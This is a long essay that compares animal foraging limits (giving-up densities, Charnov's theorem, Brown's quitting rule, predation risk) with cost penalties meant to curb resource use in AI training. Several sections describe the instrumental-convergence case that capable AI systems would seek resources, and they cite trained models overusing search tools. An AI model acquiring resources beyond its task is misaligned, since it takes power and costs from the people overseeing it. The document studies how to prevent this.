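# Energetic cost, satiation and optimal foraging as limits on acquisition in animals, and as a model for cost penalties in AI training

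## Why animals stop acquiring, and why this matters for AI training

Animals seldom eat all the food they can reach. Behavioural ecologists explain much of this restraint by the drawbacks of feeding, which burns energy, takes time and exposes the animal to predators. Physiologists point to satiation, the fall in an animal's motivation to acquire something once it has enough. Both explanations interest people who train AI systems, because a system that can search the web or run programs may use far more resources than its task requires. A common remedy is to penalise the system during training for the resources it uses. It is an open question whether such penalties work the way the drawbacks of feeding do in animals.

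Johnson and De León (2015), in *Effect of an Invasive Plant and Moonlight on Rodent Foraging Behavior*, measured this restraint in wild voles and mice on the dunes of Humboldt Bay in northern California. At dusk they put out plastic tubs, each holding 10 g of shelled sunflower seed mixed into a litre of sand, and the next morning they sieved the sand and weighed the seed left. Half the tubs stood in dense beach grass, where plants covered 92% of the ground, and half on restored dunes with 45% cover. The rodents left more seed on the more open restored dunes, roughly 0.7 g more per tub in one of the two analyses.

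A rodent digging in such a tub finds the first kernels quickly and the later ones slowly. It leaves when the next kernel is no longer worth the energy, the danger and the time it could spend feeding elsewhere. Ecologists call the amount of food left behind the giving-up density. Seed, sand and nights were the same in both habitats, so something about the open dunes made the rodents leave sooner. Johnson and De León attribute this to the rodents' perceived risk of predation, though they inferred that risk from the leftovers and did not measure it separately. The effect of moonlight was less clear. Leftovers were largest at the location with an intermediate amount of moonlight, but each of the three locations was tested in a different week with a different average amount of moonlight, so the averages cannot separate the effect of moonlight from that of location.

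### Fitness and reward

Natural selection explains why mice stop foraging even though they do not calculate these costs. Individuals differ and pass some of their differences on to their young, so traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations, and food raises fitness only through what the animal does with it, such as surviving the winter or feeding a litter. The first gram of seed may prevent starvation, but the tenth adds much less. The danger of staying does not shrink in the same way, because an owl can strike as easily in the last minute as in the first. Mice that always dug for the last kernel would therefore tend to leave fewer descendants than mice that gave up earlier, and giving up earlier would become more common.

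Reinforcement learning trains a computer program's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the program observes. In a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, which may be a request to a calculator or search engine. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Repeating this many times can produce skilled behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed.

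Reward plays roughly the same role in training as fitness does in evolution, because behaviour that scores well becomes more common. The analogy is loose, since engineers choose the reward and can change it, whereas nobody sets fitness. A high reward describes the attempts that shaped the policy. The finished policy does not necessarily represent the reward or pursue it, just as a mouse does not pursue fitness.

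### The argument that most goals call for resources

The case for expecting acquisitiveness in AI systems, meaning a tendency to gather more resources than the present task or need requires, rests on an argument about goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that acquiring resources is one of them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot built only to play chess. Space, time, free energy and matter would all help it play, so a capable enough robot would try to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

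Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A tendency to pursue such an aim, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, is a convergent drive. Bostrom was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so.

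Bostrom's argument about resources is largely about what an agent must expend to acquire them. He rejected the objection that an agent with modest needs and no rivals would stop at some modest level, because it could always put surplus matter into faster computing, backups or defences. A single self-reproducing space probe could bring in the resources of a large part of the universe, and the agent would only have to expend the resources needed to launch it. When acquisition takes so little, even steeply declining returns might never halt it. He also allowed that an agent without such technology may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort.

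*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this point mathematically. Its agent acts in a universe of separate regions and may be indifferent to what happens in some of them. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that uses nothing up permanently and yields some new resource. If the agent is indifferent to that region and has the necessary resources idle, adding the cheap lunch to its plan never makes the plan worse. The extra resources may also open up valuable actions elsewhere, so the agent will generally take cheap lunches unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. The result depends on the acquisition replacing whatever resources it uses.

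In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help with many aims, yet Gallow has no plan to become a billionaire because the wealth is not worth the time it would take and the attempt might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to hoard resources. Gallow modelled an agent with randomly drawn desires and found that those desires were biased towards acts that leave more choices open later, but not towards gathering resources as such. Gallow also doubts that costs must fall as intelligence rises, because a cost is something the agent does not want, so any claim about its size is also a claim about the agent's desires. Both sides treat gathering as dependent on its cost to the agent, but they disagree about how low that cost would be for a very capable machine.

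All of these arguments concern agents that reason about means and ends, but a trained policy might over-acquire without such reasoning. Suppose engineers train one policy on thousands of different tasks, and in most of them the attempts that began by collecting information or tools scored a little better. Each adjustment would strengthen collecting, and the policy could develop a general habit of collecting, even in tasks where it is useless. This is a conjecture, and the nearest evidence is partial. *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with search tools tend to call them excessively, because the training rewards accuracy above all. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents in the survival game Crafter quickly gathered wood, saplings and other materials and built things with them, but they had been trained to maximise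 their control over the game world. Their behaviour is good evidence that control requires resources, but weak evidence that training on many unrelated tasks would teach the same habit.

### Charging for use

A cost penalty is an amount that engineers subtract from an AI system's training reward for each unit of effort or resource it uses, such as tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), tool calls or time. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each call to a search engine subtracts 0.1. A correct answer then earns 0.9 after one search and 0.4 after six, so training makes the shorter route more probable. Without the penalty, both attempts earn 1, and nothing discourages the five extra searches. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes this problem in standard training and adds a penalty, weighted at 0.5, for calls that a second language model judges unnecessary.

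Engineers set these penalties in different ways. In *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small language models, a model loses 0.2 of its tool reward if it uses a calculator on a problem that does not need one, and the penalty is the same however many needless calls it makes. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) applies no penalty until the model exceeds a budget, which is six calls for a task that needs four. *LightSearcher* records the fewest searches the model has used to answer a question accurately and penalises only searches beyond that number. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may push a model into avoiding tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

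### A price and a set point

A per-call penalty reduces the reward each time a model makes a call. Satiation, in its simplest form, depends instead on a set point, which is the level of an internal quantity, such as stored energy, that a regulating system acts to restore.

Take an agent for which every unit it gathers is worth 5. At a price of 3 per unit it gains 2 on each, so it takes everything there is. At a price of 6 it loses 1 on each and takes nothing. No price makes it want to stop partway (at exactly 5 it is indifferent). A moderate stopping point requires a benefit that tails off. Let the benefit of $x$ units be $10\sqrt{x}$ and the price 1 per unit, so that the net payoff is

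$$10\sqrt{x} - x.$$

The agent's net benefit, $10\sqrt{x} - x$, peaks when the next unit adds as much benefit as penalty. This happens where $5/\sqrt{x} = 1$, so the agent stops at 25 units. If the benefit is multiplied by ten and the penalty stays the same, the condition becomes $50/\sqrt{x} = 1$ and the agent stops at 2,500. More generally, with a benefit of $b\sqrt{x}$ and a penalty of $p$ per unit, the agent stops at $(b/2p)^2$ units. Making resources ten times more valuable, or the penalty ten times smaller, multiplies the amount it acquires by a hundred. To hold the agent at 25 units after the tenfold rise in benefit, the engineers would have to notice the change and raise the penalty to 10 per unit.

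An agent with a set point of 25 stops at 25 in both cases, because its payoff depends on how close it is to 25, say $-(x-25)^2$, and multiplying that payoff by ten doesn't move the peak.

A saturating benefit behaves more like the set point than like the square root, because it slows and eventually stops growing, whereas $\sqrt{x}$ slows but never stops. Suppose the benefit is $10x - 0.2x^2$ up to 25 units and stays level after that. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the agent stops at 22.5 units. If the benefit is ten times as large, the agent stops at 24.75, and it never goes past 25 however large the multiplier.

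| Benefit of $x$ units | Price per unit | Units taken | Units taken if the benefit is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5x$ | 3 | all | all |
| $5x$ | 6 | none | all |
| $10\sqrt{x}$ | 1 | 25 | 2,500 |
| $10x - 0.2x^2$, level after 25 | 1 | 22.5 | 24.75 |
| closeness to a set point of 25 | ignored | 25 | 25 |

The saturating benefit still needs a cost penalty, however small. Without one, the agent neither gains nor loses by acquiring more than 25 units, so it has no reason to stop. Bostrom makes a related point in a footnote about an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Its goal limits only the number of paperclips, so after making them it could spend further resources checking that there really are 32, and then checking again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if using resources carries no penalty and it has nothing better to do.

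The Humboldt Bay rodents took less seed from the open tubs than from the sheltered ones, so they behaved at least partly as if they were weighing food against danger. An animal that always fed to a fixed level would have taken the same amount from both. A set point alone is a poor guide to feeding because it doesn't adjust when circumstances change, and a vole that ate its usual amount with an owl overhead would be likely to get killed.

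### Four views and the questions that divide them

There are four competing views on whether these limits are a fair model for cost penalties. On the cost view, costs restrain any optimised agent, so penalising resource use should restrain a trained policy much as the costs of feeding restrain a forager. On the satiation view, engineers should copy satiation instead, by rewarding a system for returning to a set level (a homeostatic reward) rather than for having more. On the missing-limits view, both limits work in animals, but AI training lacks what makes them work. On the no-drive view, a trained system has inherited no drive to acquire, so there is no animal-like drive to limit.

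The views part on four questions, two about animals and two about artificial agents:

1. Do animals stop because food is costly or because they have enough?
2. Do the limits survive when an animal can store its surplus, or when its conditions change?
3. Does a cost that engineers charge during training restrain an artificial agent, including after training, when the charge has gone?
4. Does a reward with an upper bound produce an agent whose acquisition has one too?

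## The view that costs restrain any forager

The argument for the cost view is not specific to biology. If an agent acts to maximise some quantity, and acquiring a resource both adds to that quantity and uses some of it up, the agent does best to stop when the next unit would cost more than it brings. Natural selection and reinforcement learning both favour behaviour that scores higher, so defenders of the cost view expect both to produce agents that stop near that point. Ecologists have spent about sixty years working out where it lies for animals, and the case for the cost view is strongest when it draws on their results.

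### From prey to patches

Schoener's *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology* dates the field to 1966, when *The American Naturalist* published two papers, one by MacArthur and Pianka and the other by Emlen. The papers differed in detail, but both proposed that animals have evolved a tendency to maximise the net energy they gain per unit of feeding time, and that this tendency explains which prey they take.

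A foraging model's currency is the quantity the animal is assumed to maximise or minimise. Fitness would be the ideal currency, but Pyke (2019) points out in *Optimal Foraging Theory* that it would be hard to vary how long an animal feeds in one place and measure the effect on its fitness. Modellers therefore use a stand-in, most often net energy per minute. Pyke thinks this is reasonable for an animal that drinks nectar, does little else while feeding and has no predators to fear. It makes much less sense for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins, or whose danger depends on where it feeds.

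The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* sets out the prey model that grew from the 1966 papers. A forager searches, meets one item at a time and either takes it or moves on. Handling an item (catching, subduing and eating it) takes time in which the forager cannot search. Imagine a lizard that meets one beetle for every 10 minutes of searching. Each beetle yields 10 kilojoules (kJ) and takes 2 minutes to handle, so a lizard that eats only beetles gains 10 kJ every 12 minutes, or 0.83 kJ per minute. It also meets ants, which yield 1 kJ each and again take 2 minutes. That is 0.5 kJ per minute of handling, below what the lizard already averages, so it does best to ignore every ant. In general a second type of prey is worth taking only if

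$$\frac{e_2}{h_2} > \frac{\lambda_1 e_1}{1 + \lambda_1 h_1},$$

where $e$ is the net energy in an item, $h$ its handling time and $\lambda_1$ the number of items of the better type that the forager meets per minute of searching. The abundance of the poorer prey does not appear in the condition. The lizard should ignore the ants even if it is standing in a column of them. But if beetles became so scarce that it met one in 50 minutes of searching, its average on beetles alone would fall to 0.19 kJ per minute, and the ants would be worth eating.

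In this model, an animal turns down food within reach only because of the time the food would take. Real animals behave roughly like this. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, cites a tabulation in which more than 75% of the relevant studies supported the prediction that foragers prefer the prey with the most energy per minute of handling. However, researchers have consistently rejected the prediction that a forager always takes or always ignores a given type of prey.

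### The marginal value theorem

In 1973 Charnov worked on a different decision, how long a forager should stay in one patch of food before moving to the next. He published the result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. In Pyke's example, a hummingbird gets nectar quickly from a fresh flower and then more slowly as the supply runs down. Another flower would be full, but getting there takes time. The theorem gives the length of stay that brings in the most energy per minute over a long series of patches.

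Let $g(t)$ be the energy that the forager gains in the first $t$ minutes in a patch, and $T$ the time it needs to travel to the next one. Each round of travelling and feeding lasts $T + t$ minutes and yields $g(t)$, so the average rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}.$$

A longer stay raises this average as long as energy is still coming in faster than the average itself, just as a student's average mark goes up whenever the newest mark is above it. The rate at which energy comes in after $t$ minutes is the slope $g'(t)$. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives the best stay:

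$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{g'(t)(T+t) - g(t)}{(T+t)^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t} = R.$$

The forager should leave when its current rate of gain has dropped to the average rate for the habitat, travel included.

Suppose a patch holds 100 kJ and a forager that stays $t$ minutes gains $g(t) = 100t/(t+5)$ kJ. The forager gets half the energy in the first 5 minutes and two thirds in the first 10, but never gets all of it. The best time to leave is when the slope of $g$, $500/(t+5)^2$, has fallen to the average rate of gain including the travel time $T$, which is $100t/[(t+5)(t+T)]$. Setting the two equal gives $t^2 = 5T$, so the best stay is $\sqrt{5T}$ minutes.

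| Travel time | Best stay | Energy taken from each patch | Average rate of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 kJ | 5 kJ per minute |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 66.7 kJ | 2.2 kJ per minute |

The forager leaves half the food behind when patches are close together and a third when they are far apart. The model includes no danger or fatigue, so the forager moves on only because staying means giving up food it could gather elsewhere.

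The formula for the best stay no longer contains the 100. If every patch held ten times as much energy, the forager would still leave after 5 minutes with half the food untouched, because the average rate it compares the patch with would also be ten times higher. The agent in the earlier square-root example lacked this protection because its penalty per unit was fixed, whereas the forager's average rate rises and falls with what the habitat offers. Pyke also predicts that foragers spend less time in each patch when patches are better on average. In the worked example, this depends on how the patches are better. More food per patch does not change the stay, but if the forager could extract half the food in 2 minutes instead of 5, the best stay for a 5-minute journey would shorten to 3.2 minutes.

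Stephens stresses that the equality of the two rates is a condition the best behaviour satisfies, not a procedure in which the animal monitors its intake and leaves when it reaches the average. Any habit that makes the animal leave at about the right moment will do. A defender of the cost view likewise claims that a well-trained policy can stop in the right place without containing anything like an estimate of costs.

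### Great tits and the energy cost of travel

Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 on great tits, which are small songbirds, in aviaries with artificial food patches. As predicted, the birds stayed longer in each patch when it took them longer to get to the next. *Optimal Foraging* reports that a model that counted only energy intake predicted stays that were too short, and that the predictions came much closer once the model also subtracted the energy the birds spent on travelling and searching. Pyke also reports good agreement when Cowie allowed for the different rates at which travelling and searching burn energy.

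It may seem odd that counting a cost makes the predicted stay longer. If travelling and feeding burned energy equally fast, the cost would lower the average rate by the same amount whatever the forager did, and the best stay would not change. Suppose instead that each minute of travel burns $k$ kJ more than a minute of feeding. The forager then has to maximise

$$\frac{g(t) - kT}{T+t}.$$

With $k = 1$ in the worked example, the best stay rises from 5 to 5.5 minutes when travel takes 5 minutes, and from 10 to 12.8 minutes when it takes 20. A cost discourages the activity that incurs it. Here that activity is travel, so the forager takes more from each patch before leaving. Anyone who argues that costs restrain acquisition has to say which activity incurs the cost.

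Agreement as close as Cowie's is unusual. Stephens recalls that he and Krebs reviewed 125 studies of the prey and patch models and counted only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies did not set out to test quantitative predictions. According to Stephens, Schoener concluded that tests had often verified the theory and that ecologists should pursue it further, while Gray judged the models dismal failures. Stephens sided more with Schoener, mainly because longer travel between patches led to longer stays in them practically everywhere that anyone had looked. He knew of only two exceptions. But he conceded that this effect does not support Charnov's theorem over other models, because any model in which animals maximise a rate predicts it, as do many looser models in which they merely prefer more food in less time.

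The looser reading is enough for the cost view, which only requires animals to respond to costs in the right direction, even if they miss the optimum. Other findings are harder to reconcile with this view. In experiments that Stephens describes, yellow-eyed juncos (small American songbirds) chose between a steady food supply and a variable one. Birds getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the steady supply, while the others preferred the variable one. A forager that maximised its average rate would have had no preference between supplies with equal averages. Stephens suggests that the juncos may have been minimising the chance of falling short of some critical amount. If so, the currency depends on the birds' needs as well as on what food costs them.

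A more important limitation for the question of acquisitiveness is that Charnov's forager never stops foraging. It leaves a half-empty patch only to start on a full one. With journeys of 5 minutes, it works through 60 patches in a ten-hour day and gathers 3,000 kJ, and an eleventh hour would add another 300 kJ. The theorem limits how much the forager takes from any one patch, but not the total. To limit the total, the model must include something else the animal could do and something it could lose by foraging.

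### Brown's quitting rule

Both enter the model in Brown (1988), *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, which he applied to the seed that four species of Arizona rodents left behind in trays of soil. According to his quitting rule, a forager that behaves optimally leaves a patch when

$$\text{harvest rate} = \text{metabolic cost} + \text{predation cost} + \text{missed-opportunity cost}.$$

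All four quantities are in units of energy per minute, so the rule has to express the danger of death in kilojoules. Morris and Mukherjee (2007), in *Is density-dependent resource harvest a reliable habitat indicator for conservation and management?*, give a version that does this and credit it to later work by Brown and by Brown and Kotler. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

$$H = C + \frac{mF}{F'} + \frac{V}{pF'}.$$

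Here $H$ is the harvest rate at which the forager quits, and $C$ is the energy it burns per minute of foraging. $m$ is the probability per minute that a predator kills it while it feeds. $F$ is the fitness it gets from foraging if it survives, and $F'$ is the fitness value of one more unit of energy. $V$ is the fitness it could gain per minute by doing something else, and $p$ is its probability of surviving the whole foraging period.

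The formula follows from weighing one more minute of feeding. The animal gains $H - C$ units of energy, each worth $F'$ if it lives to use them, so the expected gain in fitness is $pF'(H - C)$. Against this, there is an extra chance $m$ of death, which would cost it the fitness $F$ that it otherwise had a probability $p$ of enjoying. The expected loss is $pmF$. The minute also costs it $V$, because it could have spent the time mating or tending its young. It should quit when the gain no longer exceeds the losses:

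$$pF'(H - C) = pmF + V.$$

Dividing by $pF'$ and moving $C$ to the other side gives the rule. The ratio $F/F'$ expresses the value of the animal's life in kilojoules. It is the amount of energy that, at the current value of a unit, would be worth as much to the animal as everything it would lose by dying.

Charnov's theorem is a special case of the quitting rule. If there are no predators and the only alternative to this patch is the next one, the missed-opportunity cost is the forager's average net rate of gain, and the two conditions are the same. If the alternative is a safe burrow, the rule also implies that an animal should stay there when even a fresh patch would not yield enough to cover the three costs.

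Foragers also have some control over the danger. *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection* (Brown, 1999) models animals that can trade food for safety in two ways, by spending less time in dangerous patches and by watching for predators while they feed. A vigilant animal lowers its own $m$ but harvests more slowly, so danger leads partly to slower feeding and partly to earlier quitting.

### How danger restrains an animal with growing stores

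The predation cost depends on how fitness rises with stored energy. For example, a forager might have stored $e = 1{,}000$ kJ and face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death per minute of feeding ($m = 0.001$). If fitness is proportional to stores, $F = e$, each unit of energy adds the same fitness, $F/F'$ is 1,000 kJ and the predation cost is 1 kJ per minute. If $F = \sqrt{e}$, each further unit adds less fitness, and the cost is 2 kJ per minute. If $F = e/(e+250)$, fitness levels off towards a ceiling of 1, and the cost is 5 kJ per minute.

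The table applies these costs to the earlier patch of 100 kJ, where the forager's harvest rate starts at 20 kJ per minute and falls as it feeds. The metabolic cost is 2 kJ per minute and the missed-opportunity cost is 1 kJ per minute. The table shows how much food the forager leaves and how large its stores would have to be before it stopped entering even fresh patches.

| Fitness from stores of $e$ | Predation cost at 1,000 kJ | Harvest rate at quitting | Food left in the patch | Stores at which a fresh patch no longer pays |
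|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F = e$, no predators | 0 | 3 kJ per minute | 38.7 kJ | none |
| $F = e$ | 1 kJ per minute | 4 kJ per minute | 44.7 kJ | 17,000 kJ |
| $F = \sqrt{e}$ | 2 kJ per minute | 5 kJ per minute | 50 kJ | 8,500 kJ |
| $F = e/(e+250)$ | 5 kJ per minute | 8 kJ per minute | 63.2 kJ | about 1,940 kJ |

The second row is the most useful for the cost view. There, every kilojoule adds as much to the animal's fitness as the first, so the animal never has enough. It still stops at 17,000 kJ, because the more it has stored, the more it would lose if an owl caught it. Danger can therefore restrain acquisition even when the benefit doesn't saturate. Metabolic and time costs alone can't do this in the example, because they total 3 kJ per minute however much the animal has. Without predators, a fresh patch is always worth foraging in.

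Where the benefit does level off, the same danger restrains the animal far more, and the stopping point shifts less when the danger changes. If the danger fell by half, the animal in the second row would double its limit to 34,000 kJ, while the limit in the last row would rise by only 44%, to about 2,790 kJ. (These figures hold the missed-opportunity cost at 1. In the last two rows that cost would grow as the stores did, because it also has $F'$ in the denominator, and the animal would stop sooner than the table indicates.) In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, an experiment with captive gerbils, those with access to extra food left more seed in the trays, as one would expect if well-provisioned animals valued further energy less.

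An observer who saw only the animal in the last row would find it hard to distinguish from one with a set point. It feeds until its stores reach about 1,940 kJ and resumes if they fall. But it has no target level, and it stops at that amount because the costs of feeding further would outweigh the benefits. A defender of the cost view can therefore explain some of the evidence that seems to support satiation. The two accounts make different predictions when the danger changes, as in the comparison of open and sheltered tubs at Humboldt Bay.

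Like Charnov's theorem, the quitting rule does not depend on scale, though for a different reason. If every unit of stored energy brought ten times as many offspring, $F$ and $F'$ would both rise tenfold, so their ratio, and therefore the predation cost in kilojoules, would stay the same. The metabolic cost would not change either, because the animal spends the same energy that it gathers. If the alternatives to foraging also became ten times as valuable, the animal would quit at the same point as before.

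### The same terms in training

A defender of the cost view would say that each term of the quitting rule has a counterpart that engineers can build into training.

| Term in the quitting rule | What the animal gives up | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest rate | nothing: this is what it gains | the extra reward to expect from one more token, tool call or second |
| Metabolic cost | energy burned while feeding | a fixed charge for each unit used |
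| Predation cost | a chance of losing everything | a chance, with each unit used, that the attempt ends without reward |
| Missed-opportunity cost | other uses of its time | a limited allowance that the system must share among several tasks |

The cost penalties that engineers use today mostly resemble the metabolic term. Under the rule, a model stops when the next unit is no longer worth its cost, so a penalty can affect where the model stops only if the next unit would incur it. The flat deduction in *ARCHER* discourages the first needless call but adds no penalty for the second. The budget in *Synthesize and Reward* allows calls without penalty up to the sixth. In foraging terms, the first scheme puts a cost on entering a patch but not on staying in it, and the second puts a cost on feeding only after a certain time.

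A fixed charge also restrains a model less when rewards are scaled up, a problem the forager does not have. Suppose a model answers questions with a search engine, and each search halves the chance that its answer is wrong, so the answer is right with probability 0.5 after one search, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and each search subtracts 0.1. The third search adds 0.125 to the expected reward, which is more than the charge, but the fourth adds only 0.0625, so the best policy makes three searches. If the engineers raise the reward for a right answer to 10 and forget to change the charge, the best policy makes six.

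Now replace the charge with a counterpart of predation. Each search carries a 10% chance that the attempt ends at once and earns nothing. If a right answer earns $r$, the expected reward after $n$ searches is

$$0.9^n\,(1 - 0.5^n)\,r.$$

This is greatest at three searches for every value of $r$, because a larger reward for a right answer also means a larger loss if the attempt ends. Engineers could get the same effect without ending attempts at random by using a discount factor, a standard device in reinforcement learning that multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step that comes before it. A discount of 0.9 per search gives the same expected reward as the 10% hazard.

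The missed-opportunity term needs no penalty. Engineers could give the model 30 searches for a batch of ten questions and let it divide them as it likes. Each search used on one question is then unavailable for the others, so the model does best to leave a question when a further search would help more elsewhere. Raising the reward for all ten answers would not change the division. But like Charnov's forager, the model has no reason to finish with searches to spare. It should keep searching until it has used all 30 or another search would not help.

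The defender can also answer Bostrom's worry that acquisition may come to take a capable agent very little effort. Better technology would lower the counterpart of the metabolic cost, but engineers can set the penalty for a tool call as high as they like, even when the call uses almost no electricity, whereas nobody chooses how much energy a vole uses in a minute of digging. An agent would also have more to lose from an attempt ending early as it became more successful, so that risk would deter it more.

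A defender of this view cannot expect a penalty on one resource to restrain the use of all of them. When travel between patches took more effort, Cowie's great tits took more food from each patch. A model penalized for each search but not for the text it writes might likewise search less and reason at greater length, or pack several questions into one search. Whether that is an improvement depends on which resource the engineers wanted to save. If they want to save several, the argument from foraging requires them to penalize the use of each in proportion to how much it matters, and to measure that use well enough to apply the penalty.

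## Evidence that metabolic limits and predators hold feeding down

Ecologists can't directly measure the three costs in the quitting rule (energy, danger and lost time) in a wild animal, so they change one cost, or find two places that differ mainly in one, and check whether the animal leaves more food or carries less fat. The evidence on danger is extensive, and some of it is experimental. The evidence on energy is thinner and supports the cost view less than one might expect.

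### Seed trays in the Arizona desert

Brown developed the giving-up density method in the early 1980s on a flat of creosote bush near Tucson (interview in Sridhar 2024, *Revisiting Brown 1988*). Ecologists already knew that desert rodents would take seed from a tray. But they couldn't use loose seed to measure the harvest rate at which a rodent quits, because the last seed is about as easy to pick up as the first. Brown therefore mixed 3 g of millet into 3 litres of sifted soil. The soil slows the harvest as the seed runs down, as in the tubs at Humboldt Bay, so the amount of seed left indicates the harvest rate at which the animal quit.

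*Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* reports results from seven days in September 1983. Brown chose the most uniform site he could find, where three plant species made up nearly all the vegetation. One species of kangaroo rat and one of pocket mouse fed there at night, and two species of ground squirrel fed there by day, so he measured the seed left in the trays after each night and each day. He identified the visitors from their footprints. The amount of seed left differed consistently between species, between trays under bushes and in the open, and between dates and stations.

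The comparison of bush and open ground is the most useful for isolating danger. Suppose one kangaroo rat visits both trays on the same night. It burns energy at about the same rate in each, and it gives up the same alternatives to be there. Writing the quitting rule for each tray and subtracting one from the other removes both of those costs:

$$H_{\text{open}} - H_{\text{bush}} = P_{\text{open}} - P_{\text{bush}},$$

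where $H$ is the harvest rate at quitting and $P$ the predation cost. Any difference in harvest rate must then come from danger. The subtraction is less safe for a ground squirrel at midday, when the open tray is also the hotter one, and it fails for comparisons between species or dates, where all three costs may differ.

Even in a clean comparison, the weight of leftover seed alone cannot distinguish early quitting from vigilance, which slows feeding. Brown later showed how to separate them. If the animal quits the open tray at a higher harvest rate, it has chosen to spend less time in danger. If it harvests more slowly in the open when the trays hold the same amount of seed, the difference measures its vigilance. Only early quitting is the kind of restraint that matters to the cost view.

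Aviary experiments can vary the danger directly. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, captive gerbils left more seed uneaten when barn owls were present. Gerbils that had received extra seed responded more strongly to the owls the following night than the others did, as the quitting rule predicts for well-fed animals.

The effect of extra food also reveals a weakness in the method. An animal leaves more food when it is frightened, but also when it is full, and food from the trays helps to fill it. Brown told Sridhar that partway through his fieldwork he was horrified to realise that he might be measuring only how much his trays had improved the rodents' lives. He stopped and extended the mathematics to account for this. He also suggested finding the point at which the animals are becoming satiated by putting out more and more food and noting when the leftovers start to increase.

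### Paying animals to take risks

Leftovers show that animals respond to danger, but not how much extra food would offset it. Brown and Kotler (2004), in *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation*, reviewed experiments that measure this amount, which they call risk titrations. Just as a chemist adds a known solution to another until it exactly neutralises it, an experimenter adds food to a dangerous site until animals use it as much as a safe one, and then records how much food was added.

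Abrahams and Dill (1989), in *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, measured how much extra food offsets the risk of predation for guppies. They let groups of ten fish divide themselves between two feeders, one of which carried a risk of predation, and assumed that the fish would spread out until none could do better by switching. Suppose each feeder supplies 21 units of food a minute, and three fish settle at the risky feeder and seven at the safe one. Each fish gets 7 units at the risky feeder and 3 at the safe one. If no fish gains by moving, the extra food that offsets the danger must be about 4 units a minute per fish. To bring the groups back to five and five, the experimenter would have to give each fish at the risky feeder 4 units more than the 4.2 it could get at the safe one. That means supplying 41 units a minute at the risky feeder, almost twice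 as much as at the safe one.

Extra food at the risky feeder fully offset the danger for female guppies, but not for males. Abrahams and Dill also combined three levels of risk with three levels of diet, and found that danger influenced females most, and males least, at the intermediate diet. This result is harder to explain, because if better-fed animals simply required more extra food to accept the same danger, the effect of danger would have risen steadily with diet in both sexes.

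Reviewing the wider literature, Brown and Kotler found that animals do require more food to accept danger as their energy state improves. They also concluded that predation can be the largest cost a forager faces, and that apparently small differences in habitat can change it a great deal. In their view, a titration often measures danger better than a count of the animals killed. This makes sense if the animals are cautious, because few will die in a place they avoid for fear of owls, however dangerous it is.

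Titrations are stronger evidence for the cost view than leftovers are, because they show that enough extra food can make up for added danger. A set point alone would not produce this trade-off. But titrations measure where animals feed and how much extra food offsets the danger, and an animal that moves to the safer feeder may still eat just as much that day.

### Sparrowhawks and the weight of small birds

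Body fat is a better record of total acquisition. Small birds in cold climates put on fat during the day and burn it to survive the night. They carry more in cold weather, but not as much as they could. Gosler's *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature* describes the fat of great tits as optimised rather than maximised, at least partly because the birds balance the risk of starving against the risk of being caught by predators.

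In the 1960s, organochlorine poisoning severely reduced the number of sparrowhawks, the great tit's main predator, in Britain. The population recovered after the government restricted the chemicals, which accidentally let biologists compare great tits with and without their main predator. Geer's *Effects of Nesting Sparrowhawks on Nesting Tits* reports that sparrowhawks disappeared from Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in the mid-1960s and bred there again from 1973. They then took 20–25% of the great tits and blue tits during the breeding season.

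Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, compared the body mass of British great tits since 1950 with changes in sparrowhawk numbers. The tits became lighter in each region around the time sparrowhawks returned there. A nationwide cause, such as milder winters, would not produce that staggered pattern. Gosler and colleagues also found that individual tits had adjusted their mass, so the average fell not only because hawks ate the heaviest birds.

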